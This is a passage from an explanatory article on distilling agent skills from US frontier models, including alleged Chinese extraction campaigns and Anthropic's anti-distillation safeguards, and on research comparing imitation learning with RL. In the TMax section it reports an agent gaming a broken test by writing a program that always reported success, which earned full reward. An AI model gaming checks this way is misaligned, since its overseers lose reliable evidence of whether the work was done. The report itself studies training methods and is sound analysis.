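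The government advisory doesn't provide much independent confirmation, because some of its details are wrong or badly explained. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in late September 2025, after the period given in the advisory. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but they describe R1 only as a model from early 2025.

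Their list for Moonshot has problems too. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on, and lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image twice, the second time under its nickname, Nano Banana.

A more serious discrepancy is that NSA, CISA and FBI repeat the claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's own account doesn't support it. Anthropic says that Moonshot's campaign targeted its Opus models and that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic didn't include.

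None of these errors disproves the main accusation, but they make it hard to rely on the agencies' judgment that distillation is the core of Chinese model development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale reflects how much the companies wanted the data, but we can't tell from it how much worse their models would have been without that data.

### Denials and a dispute over permission

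Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said at that point that he couldn't yet judge if Moonshot had copied his company's models. The journalist Xinmei Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that outside researchers objected that the US government had published no evidence, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. Those innovations are at most a partial defense, since a model with an original design can still be trained on copied data.

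According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique when US officials raised the issue at meetings in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. The investigation also found that Chinese government policies encourage distillation but don't tell companies to distill American models. Some Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organized collection of training data begins.

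American companies also distill competitors' models. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had "partly" used distillation on OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called it a general practice in the industry, according to a post on the blog DSHR (2026). CyberScoop reports critics' argument that the accusers trained their own models largely on other people's content, and describes the lawsuits over that training. Even the Trump administration supports what its technology adviser Michael Kratsios calls legitimate distillation, but it objects to large, covert distillation aimed at proprietary technology.

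Much of the dispute concerns permission. The training method can be the same in an approved project and a forbidden one. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and as IBTimes UK notes, the allegations mostly concern breaches of service agreements and haven't been established in court. Anthropic's claims about stolen payment cards and login credentials would be more serious if proven.

Reuters based its investigation on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, many of which describe distillation openly. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to build 10,750 bilingual training examples for a Qwen model. In a 2026 project closer to agent training, researchers from the university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train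 a smaller model. These cases are better documented than the secret campaigns because the researchers described their own work. They also resemble what Yang and colleagues did in the United States with Claude.

### From copying style to copying ability

In 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* gave early reason to doubt that this sort of copying worked. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters often judged the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the training data covered closely. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more by improving their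 base models.

Developers now have much stronger base models, as the 2023 researchers recommended. They also train on agent trajectories, which show how an agent searched, what it tried and how it responded to errors, while a chat answer mostly shows a conclusion. Researchers also test agents by running their code, so a more convincing style couldn't explain why SERA's student roughly doubled its score on SWE-bench Verified.

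The 2023 finding about coverage seems to have held up better. In the OpenThoughts-Agent team's tests, SERA-32B beat its base model by 20 points on SWE-bench Verified, the kind of task it had trained on, but by only two points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic, however, claims that distillation now transfers capabilities much more broadly. It says its own research found that a student of a frontier model could help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. That's plausible if the student already knows the subject and mainly gains better reasoning, but Anthropic gives no figures.

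The open experiments give a rough idea of whether the alleged campaigns were large enough to matter. Nvidia's trajectories average about 30 tool calls. If every exchange with Claude were one step of a trajectory that long, the February and September counts would correspond to these amounts:

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Trajectories, at most | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 5,000 | SWE-smith trained on 5,016 |
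| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 113,000 | OpenThinkerAgent-32B trained on 100,000 |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 5 million | Nvidia collected more than 1 million |

Much of the traffic wasn't agent work, so the real numbers would be lower. In February, for example, Anthropic listed DeepSeek's targets as general reasoning, grading, and rewording politically sensitive answers. Still, even the smallest campaign in the table could in principle have yielded a dataset like SWE-smith's, which was enough to turn a student model with almost no skill at agentic coding into a working coding agent. A company whose model is already strong would probably gain less from the same data, but we can't work out how much less from the number of exchanges.

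A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them gave a figure for its effect. To measure it, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the copied data, as Nvidia did when it removed the trajectories from its mid-training blend. The accused companies could run that experiment but have little reason to publish the results.

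### Tighter defenses and the reports about GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic now summarizes Claude's reasoning, blocks requests that look like extraction, searches for groups of coordinated accounts, and sometimes asks suspicious users to prove their identity. The US agencies recommend similar monitoring and suggest subtly changing replies to suspected copiers so that the replies are less useful for training. A legitimate customer flagged by mistake might then get worse answers without knowing why.

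On October 12 Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said the false-positive rate was below 0.1%. Zhipu, which Anthropic named as one of the companies involved, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

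Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the figure would also fall if copiers learned to avoid detection. The more precise version of the claim, a reduction of 10 to 100 times, refers to reasoning tokens. Hiding Claude's reasoning does less to protect its actions, because the customer's harness has to receive an agent's commands to run them. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't prevent anyone from using Claude's grades as rewards.

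Stronger defenses at one company may also send copiers to another. Anthropic says that after Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's cyber skills, Zhipu's staff turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought these models had weaker safeguards. In late October, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) identifies these as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies toward OpenAI.

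This would fit the earlier pattern, but there is much less evidence for it than for the campaigns against Claude. The sources are unnamed, nobody has published technical records, and according to IBTimes UK, none of the three companies had publicly confirmed the claims when the story appeared.

No defense can recover data that a copier has already saved. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly. If Anthropic's account is right, Alibaba could keep training new Qwen models on the answers it collected from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, however well Anthropic protects the next Claude.

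## Agents trained on recordings of people

Most of the copied agents described so far probably got their skill, directly or indirectly, from models trained with RL, such as Claude and the GLM models. But agents can also learn by imitating recordings of people. A regulator who controlled RL might therefore not control copied agents, even eventually, because copiers could still get new skill from those recordings.

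This claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that only RL creates agent skill. The weak version accepts that models can also learn such skill from people, but holds that RL is the cheapest way to get beyond what the recorded people could do. Agents trained on recordings of people can test both versions, as long as no RL-trained model helped to make them. (People learn partly by trial and error themselves, but no rule about training AI models would cover that.)

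### Browsing the web in 2021

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early example from OpenAI, gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands for searching Bing, following links, scrolling and quoting passages to support an answer. GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so the researchers collected about 6,000 recordings of people using the browser to answer questions, most of them from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. They then trained GPT-3 on the recorded commands by behavior cloning.

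To improve on the cloned model, the researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 human judgments of which of two answers was better. RL against this reward model produced answers that people preferred to the cloned model's 58% of the time. The researchers got a larger gain without changing the cloned model's weights. They had it answer each question 64 times and used the reward model to pick one answer, which people preferred to a single answer from the cloned model 68% of the time. Adding RL to this procedure helped little. Careful tuning of the cloned model had already closed much of the gap the researchers first saw between cloning and RL.

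People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time. Without this selection, the cloned model was probably worse than the demonstrators. If preferences combine as chess ratings do, the two percentages imply that people would have preferred its answers about 37% of the time. Doubling the number of recordings improved the model only slightly, so that people would have preferred its answers to the previous version's about 53% of the time. If that trend had continued, matching the demonstrators by cloning alone would have taken about fifteen times as many recordings.

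GPT-3 learned to browse without RL, but it needed human judgments of its answers to outperform the people it copied. Choosing from 64 answers also takes about 64 times as much computation per question as generating one, and Nakano and colleagues found RL useful when less computation was available.

### Learning Minecraft from online video

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, tested imitation on much longer tasks. They trained a model to play the building game Minecraft with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, at 20 actions per second. The internet has plenty of Minecraft video, but it doesn't show which keys the player pressed. The researchers recovered them in three steps:

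1. They paid contractors to play while software logged every key press and mouse movement, which gave 1,962 hours of labeled play.
2. They trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings. It works out which action the player took at each moment, using the frames before and after. It got 90.6% of key presses right.
3. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained the player on the result by behavior cloning.

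The inverse dynamics model's task is easier than the player's because its input includes what happened next. If a menu opens, somebody must have pressed the key that opens it. The player has to choose an action without that information.

| Training | Most advanced result |
|---|---|
| RL from random weights | some sticks, but no reliable supply of logs |
| Cloning on online video | wooden planks and an occasional crafting table |
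| The same, then cloning on recordings of house-building | stone tools |
| Cloning on online video, then RL | iron ore and furnaces |
| Cloning on online video, then on early-game video, then RL | a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

RL failed without imitation because the model almost never got a reward by chance. Getting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and the researchers estimate that a player acting at random has a one in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion. The cloned model could get logs and make planks, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. After further cloning on recordings of house-building, it could make stone tools, which takes a proficient person 2.3 minutes and about 2,790 actions.

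RL then improved the player a lot. It trained for 1.3 million ten-minute games, or roughly 200,000 hours, nearly three times the length of all the video. By the end, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found diamonds in almost 20%. People who tried to make a diamond pickaxe in the same time reached these steps in 57% and 15% of games. However, they made the diamond pickaxe itself in 12% of games, compared with 2.5% for the trained player.

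The player still depended on what it had copied during RL, when Baker and colleagues penalized it for drifting too far from the cloned version. Without the penalty, it got no further than making crafting tables, probably because it forgot later skills while practicing earlier ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strong claim, since the player learned its basic skills from imitation and RL alone taught it almost none. They fit the weak claim better, because RL made the player better than people at making iron pickaxes. But they don't prove that RL was necessary for getting diamonds. The cloning experiments concentrated on the first few minutes of the game, so they don't show how far a player could get by copying many recordings of people hunting for diamonds.

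### 22,625 tasks on people's own computers

Researchers now use the same approach for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) released AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 tasks that students, crowd workers and staff of annotation companies recorded over six months on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. The tasks average 18.6 steps and cover more than 140 applications.

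A raw recording contains thousands of tiny mouse movements, which software merges into clicks, drags and typed text before pairing each action with a screenshot from just before it. For a click, the screenshot must be from before the mouse started moving. Otherwise the pointer would already be on the right button, and the student could learn to click wherever the pointer was.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several open models that can read images, and did no RL themselves. They tested the models on OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop in which a program checks whether the agent succeeded. The table gives scores with a limit of 100 steps.

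| Model | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, before this training | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, before this training | 5.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 31.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their full training methods, but they almost certainly used RL for these three models. OpenCUA-72B beat two of them and trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 points. The comparison dates from October 2025, so it doesn't show how far agents trained by imitation trail the best agents now.

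### How much of OpenCUA came from other models

These scores don't refute the strong claim for modern agents, because the skill didn't come only from people. When Wang and colleagues trained an agent on only the screenshots and actions from about 27,000 recordings, it scored 4.4% on OSWorld. Their full method, which added reasoning text, took a 7B model to 18.5% with the same number of recordings. Some of the gain may come from other changes, such as showing the model several earlier screenshots, but the researchers consider the reasoning text crucial.

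Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that reasoning. For each step, it was given the task, the screenshots and the person's action, with a red marker on any click, and it wrote reasoning that led to the action. It also checked whether the action had worked. Training skipped the steps that Claude judged wrong, but Claude's reasoning for later steps could mention the mistake and explain how to correct it. In a separate test, a student scored 15.3% with this more reflective reasoning and 11.5% with a shorter style.

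In OpenCUA, people chose the actions and Claude explained them. RL probably helped Claude learn to plan and notice mistakes, so the student may have learned some of that ability from Claude's explanations. People could have explained their own actions while they worked, but OpenCUA doesn't test this, so it's unclear whether Claude's skill was necessary or using Claude was just cheaper than asking the people.

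The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, also trained directly on 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 produced on Ubuntu with the help of Jedi, a model that locates items on the screen. Its 45.0% score therefore comes from copying both people and a model that OpenAI had very probably trained with RL.

OpenCUA-32B didn't use those trajectories, but its base model had already been through RL. Qwen, the Alibaba team that made the base model, says it used RL to improve the 32B version, with results that included better mathematics and answers closer to what people prefer. According to *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the base models for OpenCUA-7B and OpenCUA-72B instead went through SFT, which included agent tasks, and then direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Direct preference optimization needs no new attempts during training, so it isn't RL as Jiang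 and colleagues use the term. However, some of the SFT data came from rejection sampling, so the SFT stage partly resembled rejection fine-tuning.

The 32B and 72B base models scored only 3.9% and 5.0%, so their earlier training can't explain much of the result by itself. But it may have made them better at learning from the recordings. OpenCUA shows that human recordings can be very useful to a model that already has other skills, but that isn't enough to test the strong claim.

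### What recordings leave out and what they cost

The person's reasoning is the most obvious thing missing from a screen recording. When someone opens a settings menu, looks around and closes it, the clicks look the same whether they were checking a fact or had opened the menu by mistake.

Recordings can also leave out mistakes. Earlier researchers asked people for flawless demonstrations, which give a student few chances to learn how to recover from errors, as with the kart driver's nearly identical laps. Wang and colleagues allowed mistakes for this reason. They also acknowledge that their annotators didn't always know the most efficient way to do a task, such as using a keyboard shortcut or writing a script. A student trained on their recordings will tend to learn the slower way too.

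It is harder to compensate for tasks that nobody recorded. The OpenCUA team rejected recordings that contained private information and let people decline to take part if they were uncomfortable with the data collection. These sensible rules probably left the dataset with few examples of work such as handling medical records or managing a company's bank accounts.

Screenshots taken only at each action also miss what happens in between. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides about 55 hours of continuous video of experts using 87 desktop applications, including the exact path of the cursor. This should help with actions such as dragging a shape in a 3D design program, where the person adjusts the movement while watching the result. But the roughly 10,000 tasks average only about 20 seconds each, so agents can't learn much about long projects from them. Nayak and colleagues leave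 it to future experiments to test whether agents learn more from video than from screenshots.

AgentNet cost about $32,000, of which $20,000 went to the annotators and most of the rest to Claude's reasoning, at about 60 cents a task. That comes to $1.41 per recording, compared with 19 cents for a SERA trajectory and 17 cents for one from Cheng and colleagues. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but once a model has been trained, its demonstrations are clearly cheaper than a person's.

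Using software to label existing video costs much less than hiring people to play or work. Baker and colleagues estimate that collecting 70,000 hours from contractors would have cost millions of dollars. Their later tests suggest that 100 hours of contractor play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train the model that labeled the online video.

### Eleven million hours of screen video

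The startup Standard Intelligence has applied this approach to general computer use with FDM-1, the cleanest recent test of whether agent skill needs RL. In *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company reports training an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and using it to label 11 million hours of screen video. It then trained FDM-1 on part of the labeled video to predict the next key press or mouse movement. FDM-1 didn't start from a language model and doesn't write out reasoning, so it avoids both main problems with OpenCUA.

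The company shows FDM-1 shaping a gear in the 3D program Blender and finding a bug in a mock banking app. After training on less than an hour of driving data, it could steer a real car around a block in San Francisco with the arrow keys. In the company's tests, training on the automatically labeled video worked better for mouse control than training on the contractors' recordings, but it improved typing more slowly. The company thinks labeling errors slowed the typing progress.

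All this evidence comes from the company, which reports no score on OSWorld-Verified or any other public benchmark. The demonstrations may also show the best of many tries, because the company's virtual machines can restart a task from a saved point thousands of times. If the claims are true, recordings of people can teach a model to operate complicated software without any RL. The evidence doesn't yet show that such a model can reliably carry out a long written request. Standard Intelligence says in *A Brief Fundraising Update* that it has raised $75 million to build models that "explore and learn like humans do", which suggests that it doesn't plan to rely on recordings alone.

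Other projects in 2026 combine human recordings with RL or use them for something other than imitation:

- *UI-Mate* (2026) trains a computer-use agent with SFT and RL. At the time of use, a person can show it a recording of a procedure, which software turns into a list of subtasks for the agent to follow.
- *Work2Skill* (2026) turns 350 human recordings into written instructions that existing agents can read. The agents need no further training to use them.
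- *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses AgentNet's recordings as part of the training data for a reward model that judges agents' work.

A reward model like that could supply the reward for RL, so recordings of people can support RL, which they might otherwise have replaced. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a framework for training agents by RL, builds its computer-use data around Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 instead of human recordings.

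### Which version of the claim survives

Agents don't always need RL. GPT-3 learned to use a browser from about 6,000 human recordings, and the Minecraft player learned to make stone tools by copying people, both without RL. An agent as good as today's best may still need RL somewhere in its history. Neither OpenCUA nor FDM-1 rules this out, because OpenCUA had help from Claude and o3, and nobody has published a comparable score for FDM-1.

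The weak claim holds up better, but it overstates the role of RL. WebGPT outperformed its demonstrators without RL by using a reward model to choose among many answers. A student can also slightly outperform its teacher by specializing, as SERA's students may have done on single codebases. But large gains beyond the recorded experts seem to require a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and RL is the most direct way to train on that information.

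Reinforcement learning (RL) is probably the cheapest way to improve an agent when a program can check the result, though none of these projects compared its cost with that of new recordings for the same gain. A smaller OpenCUA model solved 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in a single attempt, and 39.2% at least once in 16 attempts. RL could use those occasional successes to make the model more reliable. That would take more computing, while new recordings would require paying more people. For work that takes weeks to judge, such as negotiating a contract, hiring an expert to demonstrate it may well be cheaper than running thousands of attempts.

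## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared on equal terms

To measure what RL adds to an agent, researchers need to train two copies of the same model, one by imitation and one by RL, on the same tasks and with the same number of attempts. Most comparisons so far don't meet these conditions. OpenThinkerAgent-32B, for example, beat the RL-trained 32B models with the help of a strong teacher model and far more varied tasks. The most closely matched experiment used mathematics questions, and the studies of agents meet only some of the conditions.

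### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Many researchers believe that imitation teaches a model to repeat its training examples, while RL teaches it skills it can use in new situations. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) reports evidence for this view. In one experiment, a model played a card game in which it had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL improved the model's score under the new rule, while SFT lowered it below its level before training. The same happened in a navigation task with changed directions. However, the model needed some SFT first to make its output format stable enough for RL.

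If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes agents memorize rather than generalize, an agent trained this way will be useful mainly on tasks like those in its training trajectories. But it may also generalize badly because it saw too few examples. SFT often shows the model one correct solution per question, while reinforcement learning (RL) has it try each question many times.

### Giving SFT as many attempts as RL

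Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected this imbalance in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics questions and tested it on twelve sets of questions from other areas, such as science, planning and Chinese-language exams. In the RL run, the model made eight attempts at each question. For SFT, the researchers varied the number of attempts in the training file and whether those attempts came from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, or from the model that the RL run produced.

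| Training | Attempts used | Average on the twelve tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT, one solution per question, by Qwen3-14B | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT, one solution per question, by the RL-trained model | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT, one solution per question, 70% by the RL-trained model | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT, all by Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT, all by the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
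| SFT, 90% by the RL-trained model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

With one solution per question, SFT roughly matched RL on mathematics but fell short outside it, as the slogan predicts. With as many attempts as RL had used, SFT matched RL on other tasks too. The mixed set's 0.6-point lead means little, because Hou and colleagues didn't measure how much scores vary between training runs. Results were similar with a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where RL scored 42.5 and the best SFT mixture, half of which came from Qwen3-14B, scored 42.6.

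About 71% of the attempts in the matched files ended in a wrong answer. Training on the 39,623 correct ones alone left SFT slightly behind RL, and adding the wrong ones closed the gap. Two language models that read samples of the wrong attempts judged the intermediate steps to be right or mostly right in 91% and 82% of cases. This may also be why failed attempts helped some of the terminal agents trained by imitation. Making several passes over a smaller file, with about the same compute, gave lower scores.

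The researchers think extra attempts help because they show rarer ways of solving a problem. A language model identified 138 methods in the attempts, including modular arithmetic and proof by contradiction. One attempt per question covered 101 of these methods, and eight per question covered 132.

They also prove a result for a very simple network on a task where each question has K possible methods and a new question requires one particular method. RL rewards every correct method equally, so the network learns them all. SFT gives more weight to methods that appear more often. The SFT-trained network does well on new questions if the required method appears in at least 1/log K of the solutions, but gets at most half of them right if it appears in 1/K or fewer. If K is 100, those thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

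The proof only loosely fits the experiment. It depends on each method's share of the data, but a larger dataset from the same model should contain each method in roughly the same proportion. The proof also favors RL by assuming it can use the exact average reward, while a real RL run learns only from the attempts it makes.

Some of the RL-trained model's apparent advantage in reasoning may come from better answer formatting. Three of the twelve tests account for about four-fifths of RL's ten-point gain. One of them, MMLU-Pro, is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing should earn about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and the student trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per question 1.1%. A score so far below guessing suggests that the student often failed to give its answer in the form the grading program expected.

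Two other limits matter more for agents. The tasks involved no tools or replies from an environment, so the student never had to handle the consequences of its earlier actions. SFT also matched RL only when at least half of its data came from the RL-trained model. When the same number of attempts all came from Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.9 points instead of 9.9. The experiment therefore shows that imitation can pass on almost everything an RL run produced, but it still depends on that run.

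The RL-trained model's attempts may also have been easier to learn from because that model started from the same weights as the student and wrote similarly. Training on the original model's own attempts would help separate the two explanations, but the study used attempts from only two other models.

### Skills in one step and behavior over many

In a Salesforce study of command-line agents, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose that SFT and RL teach different things. In their account, SFT and earlier training supply skills that fit into a single step, such as writing a correct search command. RL shapes behavior across steps, such as checking a result before submitting it or giving up on an approach that keeps failing. In the calendar example, knowing how to run the tests is a skill, and deciding to run them before submitting is a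 behavior.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 78,000 recordings from the OpenThoughts collection, then trained it with RL on about 3,500 synthetic terminal tasks. They ran the agent on 589 tasks from four benchmarks, before and after RL. For each run, GPT-5.4 marked which of 60 skills appeared, and a simple program measured 12 behaviors, such as the share of commands that nearly repeated an earlier one. They then tried to predict whether the agent had solved the task, using the skills and the behaviors separately.

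They report the accuracy of these predictions as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task is ranked above a randomly chosen unsolved one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the behaviors had an AUC of 0.64 before RL and 0.74 after it. Predictions based on the skills had an AUC of about 0.55 both times, even with the type of task included.

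Two controlled experiments add some support. In one, Yao and colleagues compared two SFT sets of 13,600 recordings, one narrow and one varied. The student models scored about the same after SFT, but the one trained on the varied set did substantially better after RL. RL on the same model without SFT gave the worst result. This fits the idea that RL depends on the model already having a range of skills.

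In the other experiment, they limited RL to two of the eight kinds of task, debugging and systems work. The agent's success rate on about 300 held-out tasks of all eight kinds rose from 32.3% to 49.2%, compared with 53.9% when it trained on all eight. On data tasks, which this RL run left out, it rose from 29.2% to 47.7%. However, the held-out tasks came from the same synthetic collection as the training tasks, so this is a fairly easy test of generalization.

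The AUC test doesn't establish whether a behavior causes failure or results from it. For example, an agent may repeat commands because it is stuck on a hard task. The researchers tested for causation directly with two behaviors by adding them to the reward. Penalizing repetition reduced it and improved the scores. Rewarding a check before submission made the agent check more often but didn't improve the scores, even though checking was the best single predictor of success.

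The comparison is also biased against skills. The paper defines a skill as the ability to do a step correctly, but the data record only whether the agent attempted that kind of step. Searching for the wrong word is recorded the same way as searching for the right one. Two of the 12 "behaviors" count error messages, which could easily reflect poor skill at single steps.

Even if RL does mostly improve behavior across steps, SFT might be able to teach the same behavior, because full trajectories show it too. The obvious test, which Yao and colleagues didn't run, would be to train a fresh copy of the SFT student on the RL-trained agent's attempts, as Hou and colleagues did for mathematics.

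### RL also transfers poorly to unfamiliar environments

RL doesn't guarantee generalization either. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested them in five: online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a Minecraft-like game (TextCraft), household chores (ALFWorld) and moving around a grid (BabyAI).

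Scores rose by between 14.9 and 78.6 points in the environment used for training, but in the other four the average gain was only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. Transfer within an environment was much better. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

How well training carried over depended on what the environments had in common. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18.5 points, probably because both require good search queries. Training on BabyAI lowered it from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on the list. SERA's student had a similar problem in Claude Code, although it had learned by imitation.

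The researchers also used a language model to sort the failed runs by cause. In every environment, more than 10% of failures involved agents that were overconfident in an early conclusion and didn't check it. This fits poorly with the idea that RL teaches agents to verify their work, but the researchers didn't do the same analysis for the untrained models, so it's unclear whether RL made the problem better or worse.

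This study has no students trained by SFT, so it can't show which method generalizes better. But it helps explain the Salesforce result, where all the tasks used a terminal and the agent kept the same commands and kinds of reply. Variety in the training data seems to help with both methods. Xi and colleagues trained an agent by RL in all five environments, one after another. It did about as well as an agent trained in all five together and kept most of what it had learned earlier. Nvidia's Lightning got much better at working in different harnesses after mid-training that included recordings from more than ten of them.

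### How much RL adds to the same model

The easiest way to measure the gain from RL is to test the same model before and after RL. The table combines the Salesforce results with those in *TMAX*, by Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), who built the original version of the task collection that Salesforce used.

| Model before RL | Tasks used for RL | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 3,500 TMax tasks, filtered for quality | average of four terminal benchmarks | 12.5 | 19.4 |
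| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 3,500 TMax tasks, chosen at random | same | 12.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no added SFT | TMax, about 13,600 tasks | Terminal-Bench Lite | 49.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no added SFT | TMax, about 13,600 tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no added SFT | SWE-smith's bug-fixing tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5 | 27.3 |

Qwen3-8B averaged 5.7 on the four benchmarks before SFT, so imitation and RL each added about seven points. The OpenThoughts-Agent project also trained an 8B student with SFT and then RL. That model averaged 17.8 in the Salesforce tests, but Yao and colleagues didn't test it before RL, so this score doesn't show how much RL contributed.

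Ivison and colleagues could skip SFT because Qwen3.5-9B already worked reasonably well as a terminal agent. Their runs lasted up to 500 steps, each with 32 attempts at each of eight tasks, so a full run had 128,000 attempts. Hou and colleagues used a similar number for mathematics, but each attempt by the terminal agent could include up to 64 tool calls. A run took one to two days on eight machines with H100 GPUs. Ivison and colleagues estimate that renting commercial sandboxes for a run would have cost about $3,150.

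RL on SWE-smith's bug-fixing tasks produced about three-quarters of the gain that the purpose-built terminal tasks did. SERA-32B, which learned from recorded changes to code repositories, improved by only two points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. These results don't clearly support the slogan, because the two agents had different base models and harnesses, and SERA's recordings included no terminal work outside code repositories.

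The quality of the verifiers affects how much RL helps. Yao and colleagues judged that more than 60% of the original TMax tasks had a fault, most often a test that an agent could pass without doing the work. One task asked for a copy of a program that compares version numbers, but the original was broken and reported success for every input. The agent noticed this, wrote a program that always reported success, and got full reward. Removing faulty tasks may account for part of the difference between the first two rows of the table, although the first run also had the penalty for repetition. Ivison and colleagues later used a language model to repair faulty tasks, and their results in the table come from the repaired collection.

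RL didn't help every model. It didn't improve Lightning in a very short run, or MidTool's 4B model when that model hadn't been mid-trained. None of these experiments put equal effort into further SFT, so they show that RL can improve a fine-tuned agent, but not whether more SFT would also have improved it.

### New ability or better reliability

An RL-trained model may solve more tasks because it has learned something new, or because it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. Yang Yue and co-authors (2025) started a dispute about which of these happens with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as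 k increased.

A small example shows how this can happen. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose there are only two tasks, and RL makes the model much better at one while it loses its occasional successes at the other.

| | Success per attempt, task A | Success per attempt, task B | pass@1 | pass@16 |
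|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 2% | 6% | 55% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

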